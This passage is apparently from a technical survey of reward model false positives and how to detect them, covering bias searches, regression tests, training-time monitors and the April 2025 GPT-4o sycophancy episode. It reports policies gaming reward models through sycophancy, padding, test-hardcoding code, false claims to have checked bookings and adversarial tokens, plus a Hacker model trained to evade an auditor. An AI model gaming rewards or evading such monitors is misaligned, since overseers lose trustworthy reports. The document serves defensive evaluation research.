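| Attribute added to the answer | Topic | Change in score | Judge preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation from a named official, with no source | Made-up events | +1.10 to +1.29 | 8–18% |
| Short explanations in brackets | The AI's consciousness | +1.47 to +2.16 | 26–39% |
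| Claim to learn continuously | The AI's consciousness | +0.57 to +0.95 | 11–12% |
| Opening claim to be objective and unbiased | Political opinions | +1.16 to +1.33 | 36–41% |
| Triple spaces between words | Political opinions | +1.00 to +1.27 | 2% |
| Praise for the user's vigilance | Conspiracy theories | +0.24 to +1.05 | 9–36% |
| Advice to see a mental health professional if distressed | Conspiracy theories | +2.46 to +3.20 | 17–26% |
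| Encouragement to gather evidence | Conspiracy theories | −0.17 to +2.08 | 11–55% |
| Checklist for reporting the behaviour | Unethical requests | +0.58 to +2.07 | 12–33% |
| Common mistakes that get people caught | Unethical requests | +0.12 to +1.87 | 21–57% |

Triple spaces gave the clearest result. A gap of 1.2 points means the reward model predicts a 77% preference for the spaced-out version, which the judge chose 2% of the time. But the bias depends heavily on the topic. When Wang and colleagues tried triple spaces on all 20 topics, the change ranged from +2.37 for conspiracy theories to −3.68 for workplace emails. It was clearly positive for 11 topics and clearly negative for seven. The claim that this reward model prefers extra spacing is therefore too broad, and a test that used only emails would have suggested the opposite.

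A description of a bias can also be too narrow. The unsourced quotations made the team suspect a more general bias towards invented detail, so they wrote a description of it by hand and tested it on the same topic. Adding specific but false details raised the score by 2.52 on average, but the judge preferred the altered answers only 16% of the time.

Two of the ten biases, the encouragement to gather evidence and the list of common mistakes, have weaker support than the others. For each, only one rewriter's pairs showed that the reward model clearly scored the feature higher and the judge clearly disliked it. Both biases still passed because each effect had to appear for two rewriters, but not necessarily the same two.

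The reward model may simply give low scores to curt refusals, which could also explain the entries about conspiracy theories and unethical requests. In many of the printed examples, the original answer is a bare refusal such as "I can't help with that," and advice to see a professional makes it several times longer. If curtness is the problem, almost any added sentence would raise the score. Adding a neutral sentence as long as the advice would test this.

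Some candidate biases failed to qualify only because the judge was indifferent. Ending a coding answer with "Hope this helps!" raised the score by about 0.9, and the judge preferred each version exactly half the time. Wang and colleagues didn't count this as an error, but the phrase adds no value, so the increase is excess reward, enough to lift a slightly worse answer above a better one.

To find out what the method misses, they planted biases. They chose three attributes that a simple program can detect: an opening such as "Sure", section headings, and lists. They added a bonus to the score of any response with the attribute. In a second copy of the scores, which stood in for the judge's scores, they subtracted the same amount from those responses. They added random noise to both copies, then checked whether step 1 proposed the planted attribute.

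The paper reports recall as curves, with only ten trials per point. Recall was highest when a moderate share of the sampled answers had the attribute, and fell when nearly all or nearly none did. It stayed fairly high even when noise almost hid the bonus. This suggests that the language model proposes many visible features whether or not they explain the scores, and that the later steps do the filtering. The experiment did not measure how many planted biases would survive the whole search.

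### Trained explanations and readable rubrics

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to read a prompt with a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring answer, and to list behaviours that might explain the difference in score. To check each explanation, a rewriter adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and removes it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower its score.

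The team first trained the explainer to imitate GPT-4o's explanations. They then ran the two-way check on the explainer's own explanations and trained it to prefer those that passed both edits over those that did not. They tested the trained explainer on 300 new pairs, with three explanations for each. The table shows the share of explanations that passed both edits for the version built on Qwen3-4B.

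| Source of the explanations | FsfairX | Skywork-V2-1.7B | RM-Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of attributes | 21.1% | 23.1% | 19.2% |
| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 35.0% | 38.1% |
| Explainer before training on the check | 32.3% | 27.1% | 38.0% |
| Explainer after training on the check | 48.4% | 41.4% | 42.9% |

Training on the check helped for all three reward models, but more than half of the final explanations still failed at least one of the edits. The rewriter may have caused some of these failures. Even so, an explanation that sounds convincing needs its own test before anyone builds a regression test on it.

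The explanations also cover good reasons for a high score, such as answering the question directly. To find likely biases, He and colleagues generated explanations for 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B and kept six behaviours that seemed unrelated to quality: padding, prestigious language, repeating the user's own details, adding related topics, assertive wording, and precise statements of uncertainty. Their example of the last adds an unsupported claim of 80–90% confidence to "You can expect around 70% accuracy". GPT-5.5 decided which behaviours were biases while grouping the descriptions, whereas Wang and colleagues had a judge compare the actual pairs.

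OpenAI's method, ARGO, describes a reward model as a whole (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, 2026). It searches for a written rubric that leads a language model judge to the same choices as the reward model. A policy is trained to write these rubrics. The judge uses each rubric to compare pairs of responses, and the policy earns more reward the closer the judge's preference probabilities are to the reward model's. Each round also adds feedback on earlier attempts to the policy's prompt.

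Sodhi and colleagues applied this to two reward models, one trained on data from people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and the other on data from experts who knew OpenAI's policies. A top-scoring rubric for the first model put relevance and concrete output ahead of accuracy, describing concrete output as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". It also listed accepting the user's premise and a confident tone among the things the model seemed to reward. The rubric for the expert-trained model penalised invented details and false claims to have done something, such as sending an email. The two groups saw different prompts and responses, so their tastes alone do not explain these differences.

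Rubrics for the ordinary users' reward model reached about 76% accuracy when trained on its scores and about 64% when trained directly on the users' choices. The post defines accuracy as agreement with the reward model on new pairs, which would favour the first group. Even at 76%, the judge and the reward model disagree on about one pair in four. A rubric that reproduces the common preferences could omit every rare false positive and lose almost no accuracy.

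A rubric can still show where to look for a bias. In a separate experiment with web pages, the rubrics gave the most weight to content, layout and typography, and less to whether the page worked. In one example, the reward model preferred a page with broken buttons because of its stronger layout. This suggests testing the reward model on two pages that look the same but where only one has working buttons.

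### Three kinds of regression test

A regression test consists of a fixed case, a required ordering, and a tolerance, and developers rerun it on every new version of the reward model. Retraining can change both the scale of a Bradley-Terry model's scores and the offset for each prompt, so a tolerance such as "below 3 points" may mean something different in the next version. Tests should therefore compare responses to the same prompt and count how often the order is wrong.

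An *invariance test* checks that a harmless rewrite leaves the ranking unchanged. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) provides a large set of these tests, built by applying 28 kinds of rewrite to RewardBench, a standard benchmark of paired responses. Some rewrites follow a template, such as adding quotation marks or spaces around punctuation. Others imitate ordinary noise, such as typos, paraphrases and speech recognition errors. A third group targets particular subjects, for example by shortening variable names in a program.

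Wu and colleagues check how the reward model ranks two answers instead of how it scores each one, because a harmless rewrite is rarely perfectly neutral. Adding ten quotation marks to each side of an answer makes it look worse, so a lower score would be fair. But if both answers have them, the better one should still rank higher.

In RewardBench, every correct mathematical answer appears in a LaTeX box, and every wrong one follows a heading that reads "Answer", so a reward model can score well by recognising the box. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, ranking accuracy fell from above 95% to 73% in one case. That reward model was also using some of the mathematics, since its accuracy would have fallen close to zero if it had relied only on the format. But the original figure overstated how well it recognised correct answers. The additional errors are false positives by ranking,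 because the model now scores a wrong answer above the right one.

The swap works so well because it gives the box to the wrong answer. Many of the other rewrites change both answers in the same way, which can hide a bias. If a reward model adds 1.2 points for triple spaces and both answers have them, the ranking stays the same. To expose the bias, the test has to put triple spaces only in the wrong answer and check that the right one still scores higher.

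Wu and colleagues tested 11 reward models, including GPT-4o used as one, and found that performance fell substantially across model types and sizes. Of the seven classifiers, the one that scored best on the original benchmark was no longer the best under 18 of the 28 rewrites. Some rewrites are more debatable than others. One adds the comment "bad" after every line of a correct program and "good" after every line of a wrong one. The comments don't change how the programs run, but they might make a human reviewer hesitate too.

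A *direction test* checks that making an answer worse, such as by changing a date, deleting a necessary step or inventing a source, lowers its score. Knox and colleagues applied the same idea to hand-written rewards for self-driving cars in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021). One of their sanity checks is whether the reward ranks a crash below standing still, and standing still below a safe, completed trip. Several published rewards failed this check.

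It is not always obvious which answer should score higher in a test. A confident answer should score higher than a hedged one if it is right and lower if it is wrong. *One Bias After Another* found that overconfidence is still a problem in high-quality reward models.

A *recorded-exploit test* stores a past false positive and checks that the reward model scores it below a trusted answer to the same prompt. Good cases include the robot that put an egg in the pot instead of an onion and any of the gibberish strings that outscored GPT-5. A retrained model might reject the exact string stored and still accept thousands like it, so the test should include variations that share the feature responsible for the false positive, which is another reason to name the bias first.

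### Running many tests at once

A reward model that passes ten tests and fails one may have a real weakness, or the failure may be chance. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Auditor*, treat this as a problem in statistics. For each pair of responses, they use the Bradley-Terry formula to compute the probability M that the reward model assigns to the preferred response. They then rewrite the prompts or the responses and compute the same probability again, M′. The null hypothesis is that the rewrite leaves the distribution of these probabilities unchanged, and the alternative is that it systematically lowers them. With D = M − M′ for each of N pairs, the test statistic is

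t = mean(D) / (standard deviation of D / √N)

If the rewrite has no effect, it should not matter which member of a pair we call M and which M′. Swapping them flips the sign of D, so the program flips the signs at random in each of B rounds and counts the rounds, c, in which t is at least as large as the real one. The p-value is (c + 1) / (B + 1). For example, if t matches or exceeds the real value in four of 999 rounds, the p-value is 5/1000, or 0.005.

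With enough pairs, even a tiny drop in M is statistically significant. Zang and colleagues therefore also compute an effect size, the mean of D divided by its standard deviation, which does not grow with N. A reward model fails a test only if the p-value is below the chosen level and the effect size is above a tolerance. It can fail without misranking any pair, because a fall in M from 0.95 to 0.85 counts as a drop even though the preferred response is still ranked higher.

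The study covered ten kinds of rewrite. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, a reward model with no weaknesses still has a 40% chance of failing at least one. The study applied these tests to 26 reward models, which makes 260 tests on chat data alone, so we would expect about 13 false alarms even if no rewrite had any effect.

One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which for ten tests lowers the required p-value from 0.05 to 0.005. It makes even one false alarm unlikely but misses many real weaknesses. Zang and colleagues instead control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false alarms among the reported failures. At a rate of 5%, at most about one in 20 reported failures should be a false alarm on average.

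They adapt the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th of L with 0.05 × k/L. It reports every test up to the last one that meets its limit. Suppose the five smallest of ten p-values are:

| k | p-value | Limit, 0.05 × k/10 | Reported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.010 | yes |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | yes |
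| 4 | 0.030 | 0.020 | no |
| 5 | 0.040 | 0.025 | no |

If the other five p-values are all above 0.05, the procedure reports three weaknesses. Comparing each p-value with 0.05 separately would give five, and the Bonferroni correction would give only one. The version in *Reward Auditor* also divides the tests into rewrites of the prompt and rewrites of the response, and sets looser limits for the group where real effects seem more common.

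On the chat data, translating the responses significantly lowered the confidence of 22 of the 26 reward models, and replacing words with synonyms did so for 20. Four reward models showed no significant drop for any rewrite. The translation result is hard to interpret because a user who asked in English may find both translated answers nearly useless, so a smaller gap between them could be reasonable.

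One of the 26 was the reward model that Wang and colleagues studied. It showed no significant drop when Zang and colleagues put extra spaces around the punctuation in prompts. Despite its similar name, that test did not detect the triple-space bias, because the bias concerns spaces between the words of a response.

To test whether the results matter for training, Zang and colleagues chose five reward models with low measured risk and five with high. They trained two policies with each, one under normal conditions and one with rewritten prompts and responses, and GPT-4o compared the two. The riskier the reward model, the worse the policy trained under rewritten conditions did against the one trained normally, with a rank correlation of −0.88. Ten reward models is a small sample, and choosing them from the two ends of the scale tends to inflate the correlation relative to what it would be across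 all 26.

### A suite for one imagined reward model

Suppose a railway company trains a help assistant with a reward model. Passengers get a full refund if their train is more than an hour late, and the assistant has no access to individual bookings. A first suite might contain five cases.

| Case | Kind | Responses to compare | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spacing | Invariance | A correct answer against a wrong one, before and after the wrong one gains triple spaces | The correct answer wins both times |
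| Layout | Invariance | A correct answer in plain text against a wrong one in bold bullet points, then with the layouts swapped | The correct answer wins both times |
| Refund amount | Direction | The same answer with a refund of 100% and of 50% | The answer with 100% wins |
| Invented quotation | Direction | A correct answer with and without a made-up quotation from the company's director | The answer without the quotation wins |
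| False check | Recorded exploit | Saved answers in which an earlier policy claimed to have checked the booking, against honest answers | The honest answer wins |

The last case uses saved answers from a failure the company has already fixed, so it allows no exceptions. The other four use 200 prompts each and need some tolerance. Suppose the current version gets 2% of prompts wrong, which is four out of 200. An equally good retrained version would fail on somewhat different prompts. If each prompt has an independent 2% chance of failing, a limit of four failures would reject an equally good version 37% of the time. A limit of eight would reject it only about 2% of the time.

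With four such cases, an equally good version has about an 8% chance of failing at least one. The company could rerun a failed case on 200 fresh prompts before anyone looks for a cause.

The prompts should cover every topic passengers write about, because the triple-space bias changed direction between topics. If the reward model raises scores for triple spaces in answers to complaints and lowers them in answers about timetables, an average over both could hide the bias. Counting failures separately for each topic would reveal the difference.

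The two spacing comparisons also distinguish a spacing bias from a failure to learn the refund rules. If the reward model scores the wrong answer higher even with normal spacing, it has not learned the rules, and correcting how it treats spaces would not help. The refund case tests this more directly because its two answers differ only in a number.

### How a reward model can pass and still be wrong

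A regression suite tests only for failures someone has thought of. Finding no false positives in a random sample of 3,000 responses puts an upper bound on how common they are in the policy's output, but passing 3,000 regression tests does not, because the tests weren't sampled from that output. Automated searches find more failures, but they don't find all of them. Wang and colleagues found candidates in only seven of their 20 topics and suspect there are more to find.

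The two responses in a pair may also differ in more than the intended feature. One of the 17 candidates was long bullet points in answers about TikTok videos. This attribute raised the score by 6.37 points with one rewriter but only 0.27 and 0.99 with the other two, so the first rewriter was probably changing something else as well. Using several rewriters exposes this problem unless they all make the same unintended change, such as adding length.

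Even a perfect pair tests only one feature, with everything else held fixed. The four independent reward models that Hahm and colleagues tried usually passed the keyword test, but best-of-N sampling still favoured answers with the keyword because the policy's good answers contained it.

The judge is another source of error. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 shared the reward model's bias toward a spurious feature, J(A) would rise above 50%, and the search would discard the attribute as a legitimate preference. Language models are often trained on similar human comparisons, so shared biases are likely for features such as formatting and tone. People could check a sample of the discarded candidates with high R(A), where a shared bias would appear.

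Finally, developers can tune a reward model to its tests. For example, He and colleagues took ordinary training pairs, added one of their six named biases to the rejected response in each, and fine-tuned reward models on these pairs. RM-Mistral-7B's accuracy on RewardHackBench, a benchmark of reward hacking, rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so targeting the biases added only about 2.5 points.

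Because the added feature always appears in the rejected response, a reward model could also do well on such pairs by penalizing the feature itself. If the feature is length, the model would pass every test that compares a padded wrong answer with a short right one, but it would give low scores to long answers that need to be long. A test suite can catch this if it includes cases in which the correct answer is the long one. Developers can keep some cases out of training and write new ones with different wording and topics for each version, so that a reward model cannot pass just by having learned the old examples.

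## Detecting false positives while a policy is being trained

Training a policy can expose reward model failures that no regression test anticipated. The policy shifts towards whatever scores well, so it is in effect searching for behaviour that the reward model overrates. Any such behaviour it finds is something the policy can produce, unlike gibberish built by an optimiser. But false positives and real improvements both appear in the training log as higher reward.

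Developers can detect false positives during training by tracking the learned reward, success on a measure not used in training (such as a simulator's record or a hidden set of tests), and how often each kind of failure occurs. If the learned reward rises while independent success falls, as in the overoptimisation curves, the policy is exploiting the reward model. If both rise, one kind of failure may still be becoming more common, which only the failure counts will show.

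### A frozen reward model in Atari games

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play nine games without access to the score. Each agent first imitated human players. A reward model then learned from comparisons between clips about 1.7 seconds long, while the agent trained on the model's predictions. New comparisons used clips from the agent's latest play. In most experiments, a program made the comparisons using the real game score.

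The team then took the reward model from the best run of each game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. A finished reward model should have made learning easier, but no new agent did significantly better than the originals. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse. Their learned reward rose steeply while their game score fell.

These reward models came from successful runs, so a reward model that works in one run is not necessarily safe for the next policy. During joint training, an agent that began to exploit an error also produced clips of the exploit, and new comparisons of those clips could correct the learned reward. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward hacking only when they froze the reward model. With joint training, they sometimes saw the game score drop temporarily as the learned reward rose, especially when the comparisons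 contained mistakes.

New comparisons help only if the judge gets them right. When human contractors replaced the program, they tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to explore in a promising direction. This trapped some agents in repetitive, fruitless behaviour.

### Success and failure rising together

In Atari, the falling game score revealed the problem, but Luo and colleagues had no such warning in their robot experiments. They fine-tuned a diffusion policy, which generates movements by gradually removing noise from random ones, to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward model, Robometer, received the instruction and eight camera frames from each attempt. The reward was its estimated probability of success at the last frame.

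The simulator separately recorded how far each drawer moved. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. A failed attempt was a *wrong-object failure* if the upper drawer, which was already partly open, opened more than 20 mm further. At the start, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and had wrong-object failures in 14.1%. The table shows the change in each rate, in percentage points, measured over 512 test attempts per trained policy.

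| Reward used in training | Training runs | Change in success | Change in wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's measure of task completion | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The uncertainty on each change is about 3 to 5 points, so training on task completion may not have affected wrong-object failures. The same training with either learned reward clearly increased them.

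The effect also appeared when the team tested the policies on a physical robot without further training. The initial policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of 120 trials, compared with 24.2% for the Robometer policies and 10.0% for the task-completion policies. The success rate rose from 10.8% for the initial policy to 17.5% for the Robometer policies and 20.0% for the task-completion policies.

### Why both usual checks passed

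Developers usually check that a reward model separates successes from failures, and that success rises during training. Robometer passed both checks.

A common measure of separation is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Robometer's AUROC on the initial policy's attempts was 0.85, where 0.5 would be guessing. But 352 of the 424 failures were attempts that achieved little, and only 72 were wrong-object failures. Against the first group the AUROC was 0.914, and against the second it was 0.539. The overall figure is their weighted average:

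(352/424) × 0.914 + (72/424) × 0.539 = 0.85

The overall AUROC hid the errors that mattered because it included the easy failures. It would have been 0.76 even if every wrong-object failure had outscored every success.

Success rose too because successes and wrong-object failures both scored higher than the many attempts that achieved little, as in the partial-reward example. In a second set of runs from a different starting policy, 302 attempts changed from ordinary failures to successes and 189 to wrong-object failures.

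Success can also fall under stronger optimisation. In another experiment, the policy could only choose among 24 fixed noise patterns. With one training method, it concentrated on the highest-scoring patterns, wrong-object failures became dominant, and success fell in both runs. A developer who waits for success to fall may therefore miss the earlier stage, when the policy is already learning the wrong behaviour.

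### Predicting the failure before training

The rule from the partial-reward example compares an outcome's mean reward with that of the outcomes it competes with, and a second task shows why those competing outcomes matter. The robot had to stack a red cube on a block, with a decoy cube of nearly the same red nearby. The initial policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy competed mainly with stacking the correct cube. Robometer gave higher scores when the cube came from one of the two positions, regardless of which cube it was.

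Luo and colleagues predicted that training would increase wrong-object stacks when the decoy stood in the favoured position, and the rate rose from 20% to 69%. They predicted no increase when the two cubes were swapped, and the rate fell from 18% to zero while success reached 88%. They also correctly predicted no increase in a third arrangement, where training included a blue decoy as well.

The resulting check has four steps:

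1. Run the initial policy.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Compare the mean score of wrong-object failures with the mean score of the attempts they compete with.

The check's prediction held in all nine studies, and the team made seven of the predictions before training. The check used between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 in a single training run. In the restricted drawer experiments, the gap between the mean score of wrong-object failures and the overall mean correlated at 0.80 with the later change in those failures. The AUROC between successes and wrong-object failures correlated with that change at only 0.10.

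To use the check, someone has to name the failure in advance and work out what it competes with. The nine studies cover only two tasks, both with failures that a simulator can label easily. A chat assistant can fail in many more ways, and it is often unclear which of its responses compete.

When the check flags a reward, optimising it more gently only slows the problem. For simulated robots, the team changed the reward instead. After each attempt, a program re-rendered the frames with every object not named in the instruction back in its starting place, then gave them to Robometer. On the drawer task, success then rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9.

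### Signals inside the reward model

A reward model reduces thousands of intermediate numbers about a response to one score, and those numbers may separate good responses from exploits even when the score does not. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier called the Auditor on the numbers from the layer just before the score. They also trained a second model, the Hacker, to get high scores from the frozen reward model while passing the Auditor.

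One study examined sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), excessive length, and code that games its tests, for instance by hardcoding the expected outputs. Among responses with a reward above 0.85, it found 32 genuine responses and 74 exploits for sycophancy, 10 and 109 for length, and 2 and 303 for code. The scores of the two groups overlapped, so no cut-off could separate them. The groups did separate along the *preference direction*, which leads from the rejected response to the preferred one in the reward model's internal space, but two genuine responses are far too few to establish a pattern for code.

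A larger test used 500 genuine responses and 500 exploits, all with a reward above 0.85. The mean rewards were nearly equal, at 0.91 for the genuine responses and 0.89 for the exploits. On average, the Auditor assigned the genuine responses a 0.89 probability of being genuine and the exploits a 0.21 probability.

The value of these results depends on the labels. The genuine examples were preferred responses from the original dataset, which the team also checked against task-specific measures. The training exploits were Hacker outputs that a filter selected because they scored well above the preferred response and pointed away from the preference direction. The Auditor might therefore have learned to recognise this difference in direction, which would not necessarily let it detect exploits in general.

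The preference direction alone doesn't explain the Auditor's result. In tests by Beigi and colleagues, the Auditor's average AUROC was 0.82 with the full filter and 0.78 when the filter ignored that direction. It was still 0.79 on a test set where the exploits followed the preference direction and the genuine responses did not.

When the team used the Auditor to scale down suspicious rewards, a policy built on Llama-3.1-8B gave in to users' wrong opinions 36.4% of the time, compared with 67.6% after ordinary training. Its helpfulness score was 78.6, compared with 79.2 after ordinary training. These results are evidence against the possibility that the Auditor had learned to tell dataset text from text written by the Hacker. If it had rejected most model-written text, the policy would have had little reward to learn from.

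The accuracy figures are also inconsistent. At high rewards, the Auditor misclassified only 4% to 9% of each group. Error rates that low imply an AUROC of at least 0.85 for every kind of exploit, but the reported values are 0.79 to 0.84. The two sets of figures must come from different test responses, and it is safer to rely on the lower reported AUROCs.

Auditors are worse at detecting exploits they weren't trained on. An Auditor trained on sycophancy detected length exploits, and vice versa, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.77. When either the training or the test involved code, the AUROC fell to between 0.55 and 0.62, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. An Auditor also can't detect a difference that never reaches the reward model, such as the hidden failure in the CUDA example.

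### Finding when hacking began

Once developers discover an exploit, they need to know when it started so they can return to an earlier version of the policy. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether automated auditors could find this point from training logs. The reward came from a language model that graded answers against a written rubric.

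To have a known starting point, the team planted biases by having a second judge add 0.5 to the score of any answer with a chosen feature: particular words, blessing phrases, self-praise or a fixed layout. They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following and health questions, with one bias per run, and six of the eight runs led to hacking. They dated the start of hacking to the step where the bonus had clearly raised the average score and the feature had become common among the top-scoring answers. This step depends on the thresholds for "clearly" and "common", so they tried 12 combinations and used the step that came up most often.

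The auditors saw the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the bonus. RHDA, a specialised agent, was the most accurate. It compared early answers with late ones, proposed a shortcut, and measured how often it appeared. It then narrowed down when the shortcut started and read high-scoring answers to check the explanation. It raised an alarm only if an explanation passed its checks.

| Auditor | Runs in which it found hacking | Total distance from the reference onsets |
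|---|---|---|
| RHDA, using Qwen3.5-plus | 6 of 6 | 120 steps |
| Claude Code, using Qwen3.5-plus | 6 of 6 | 198 steps |
| Claude Code, using Claude Opus | 6 of 6 | 274 steps |
| Claude Code, using Claude Haiku | 6 of 6 | 420 steps |
| Fixed monitor, using Qwen3.5-plus | 3 of 6 | 217 steps over three runs |

Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, found hacking in every run, although some repeated attempts did not detect it. Its estimates of when hacking began were erratic. With Haiku, it placed one onset at step 158 when the reference was step 460, and with Opus, it placed another at step 121 instead of 301.

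The fixed monitor read three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judged each step separately. It missed half the cases, and access to the scores did not help. A blessing at the end of one answer looks harmless, and only a comparison with earlier answers shows that the policy has started adding them regularly.

RHDA's lead over Claude Code with the same underlying model is less certain than it appears from the totals, because 104 of Claude Code's 198 steps came from a single run. The comparison includes only runs where hacking occurred, so it does not measure false alarms. RHDA also worked from complete logs after training, which is easier than raising an alarm in time to stop a run.

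On each dataset, hacking began earlier when the planted feature had been more common in successful answers, relative to unsuccessful ones, during the first 60 steps. With only three hacked runs per dataset, this pattern is suggestive at best, but it fits the earlier finding that trigger phrases spread more easily when they appear in better answers.

The runs also show how an outside measure can fail. After training on instruction-following with the self-praise bias, the policy scored 23.7 on IFBench, which tests whether answers follow instructions, compared with 33.3 after clean training. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, the self-praising policy scored higher than the clean one, 10.5 to 8.5. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that some of the learned habits also raise that judge's scores.

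### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar problem with a released product. On 25 April 2025 it finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of what made the update sycophantic. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. Each change in the update had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal,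 which had been holding sycophancy in check.

Before release, the automated test results were generally good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in OpenAI's A/B test seemed to like it. But such A/B tests rely on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. These are close to what the new reward signal measured, so they could not check it independently. No test in the release process measured sycophancy.

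Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the positive results and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April, two days after the rollout finished, the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day.

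OpenAI published the account a week after the release and called its explanation an early assessment. The account includes no measurements of how much each change contributed, so the thumbs signal is a plausible but unproven cause. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behavioural problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

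## How far false positives persist across kinds of reward model

OpenAI believes that its primary reward signal had been limiting GPT-4o's sycophancy until the April update weakened that signal. If so, one reward signal can compensate for another's errors, which is the idea behind combining several reward models. Other designs are meant to make fewer errors by scoring each step of an argument, writing out a verdict, observing a robot at work or running code. Researchers have found false positives in all of these designs, though the errors differ by design.

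### Ensembles

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models and combines the scores. Reward models that differ only in their random seed often disagree about unfamiliar responses, so combining them should cancel some of their errors. Suppose member k of the ensemble gives response y the score

r_k(y) = R(y) + s(y) + e_k(y)

Here R is the true reward, s is the error that all members share, and e_k is the error specific to member k. If the individual errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1 point, the average of five has a standard deviation of 1/√5, or about 0.45 points. Averaging doesn't reduce s. If every member adds 1.2 points for triple spaces, the average also adds 1.2 points, regardless of the size of the ensemble.

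A more conservative ensemble uses the lowest of its members' scores, so it overrates a bad response only when every member does. Suppose each of five members overrates 10% of bad responses. If their errors are independent, all five overrate only one bad response in 100,000. If their errors have the same cause, all five overrate the same 10%, and using the lowest score removes none of these false positives.

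Using the lowest score in an ensemble also produces false negatives. If each of five members independently underrates 10% of good responses, the lowest score underrates 41% of them. Bradley-Terry models also need a common zero point, because each model's scores on a prompt have an arbitrary offset, and one member may score lowest for that reason alone.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues found that cautious ways of combining reward models led to less overoptimisation than using a single one. But a larger reward model supplied the true reward, so the experiment could not detect errors that the larger model shared. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that ensembles reduced reward hacking, and did so more when their members had different pretraining seeds than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Neither kind of ensemble eliminated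 it, because the members all made some of the same errors.

Reward models trained on the same comparisons will usually share any bias in those comparisons, as WARM's members did in Hahm and colleagues' keyword experiment. Models trained on comparisons from different judges, or on different policies' responses, would be more likely to disagree about a spurious feature.

### Process reward models

A reward model that scores only complete answers can overlook a false step in a fluent solution. A process reward model scores every step, so a false step should lower the overall score. *Reward Under Attack* turned the step scores into one reward in two ways for the mathematics models it tested. It used the last step's score for the Skywork models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, because they estimate at each step how likely the solution is to succeed. It used the lowest step score for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B,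 because that model locates the first wrong step.

The researchers first made harmless edits to written solutions, such as rephrasing a step or making it wordier. On average, these edits changed the scores of the two 7-billion-parameter models by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Other edits should have lowered the scores a lot.

| Edit | Average change, Qwen | Average change, Skywork |
|---|---|---|
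| Numbers in the question changed, solution left alone | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption added to the reasoning | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Solution paired with an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

The paper says the two models have complementary weaknesses, because Skywork reliably penalises a solution to the wrong question and Qwen mostly does not. The averages don't support this, since Qwen's score fell further than Skywork's for every edit except removing the question. The paper also gives Skywork's most common drop for a wrong question as about 0.8, which is hard to reconcile with its average drop of 0.20. It suggests that an ensemble of process reward models with complementary strengths might be more robust, but it did not test one, and there is little reason in these figures to expect much from combining these two.

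The researchers then took eight flawed solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students. They used gradients to search for 100 tokens that would raise the scores of all eight, and added the same tokens to eight flawed solutions to problems from the 2025 competition.

| Process reward model | 2024 score, before and after | 2025 score, before and after | Volume around found tokens | Volume around random tokens |
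|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5B | 0.24 → 0.95 | 0.31 → 0.92 | 1.49 | 0.69 |
| Skywork, 7B | 0.29 → 0.35 | 0.32 → 0.38 | 1.03 | 0.72 |
| Qwen, 7B | 0.66 → 0.44 | 0.29 → 0.25 | 1.57 | 0.42 |

The smallest model had a false positive that worked almost as well on new problems as on the ones used to find it. The volume is the size of the high-reward area around the tokens, so when it is large, the reward stays high after small changes to those tokens.

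Qwen had the largest volume, yet its flawed solutions scored higher with no added tokens. Volume combines height and width, so a broad area of middling reward can have a larger volume than a narrow area of high reward. Small differences in the table also mean little because the samples are tiny. Without added tokens, Qwen's average was 0.66 on one set of eight flawed solutions and 0.29 on the other.

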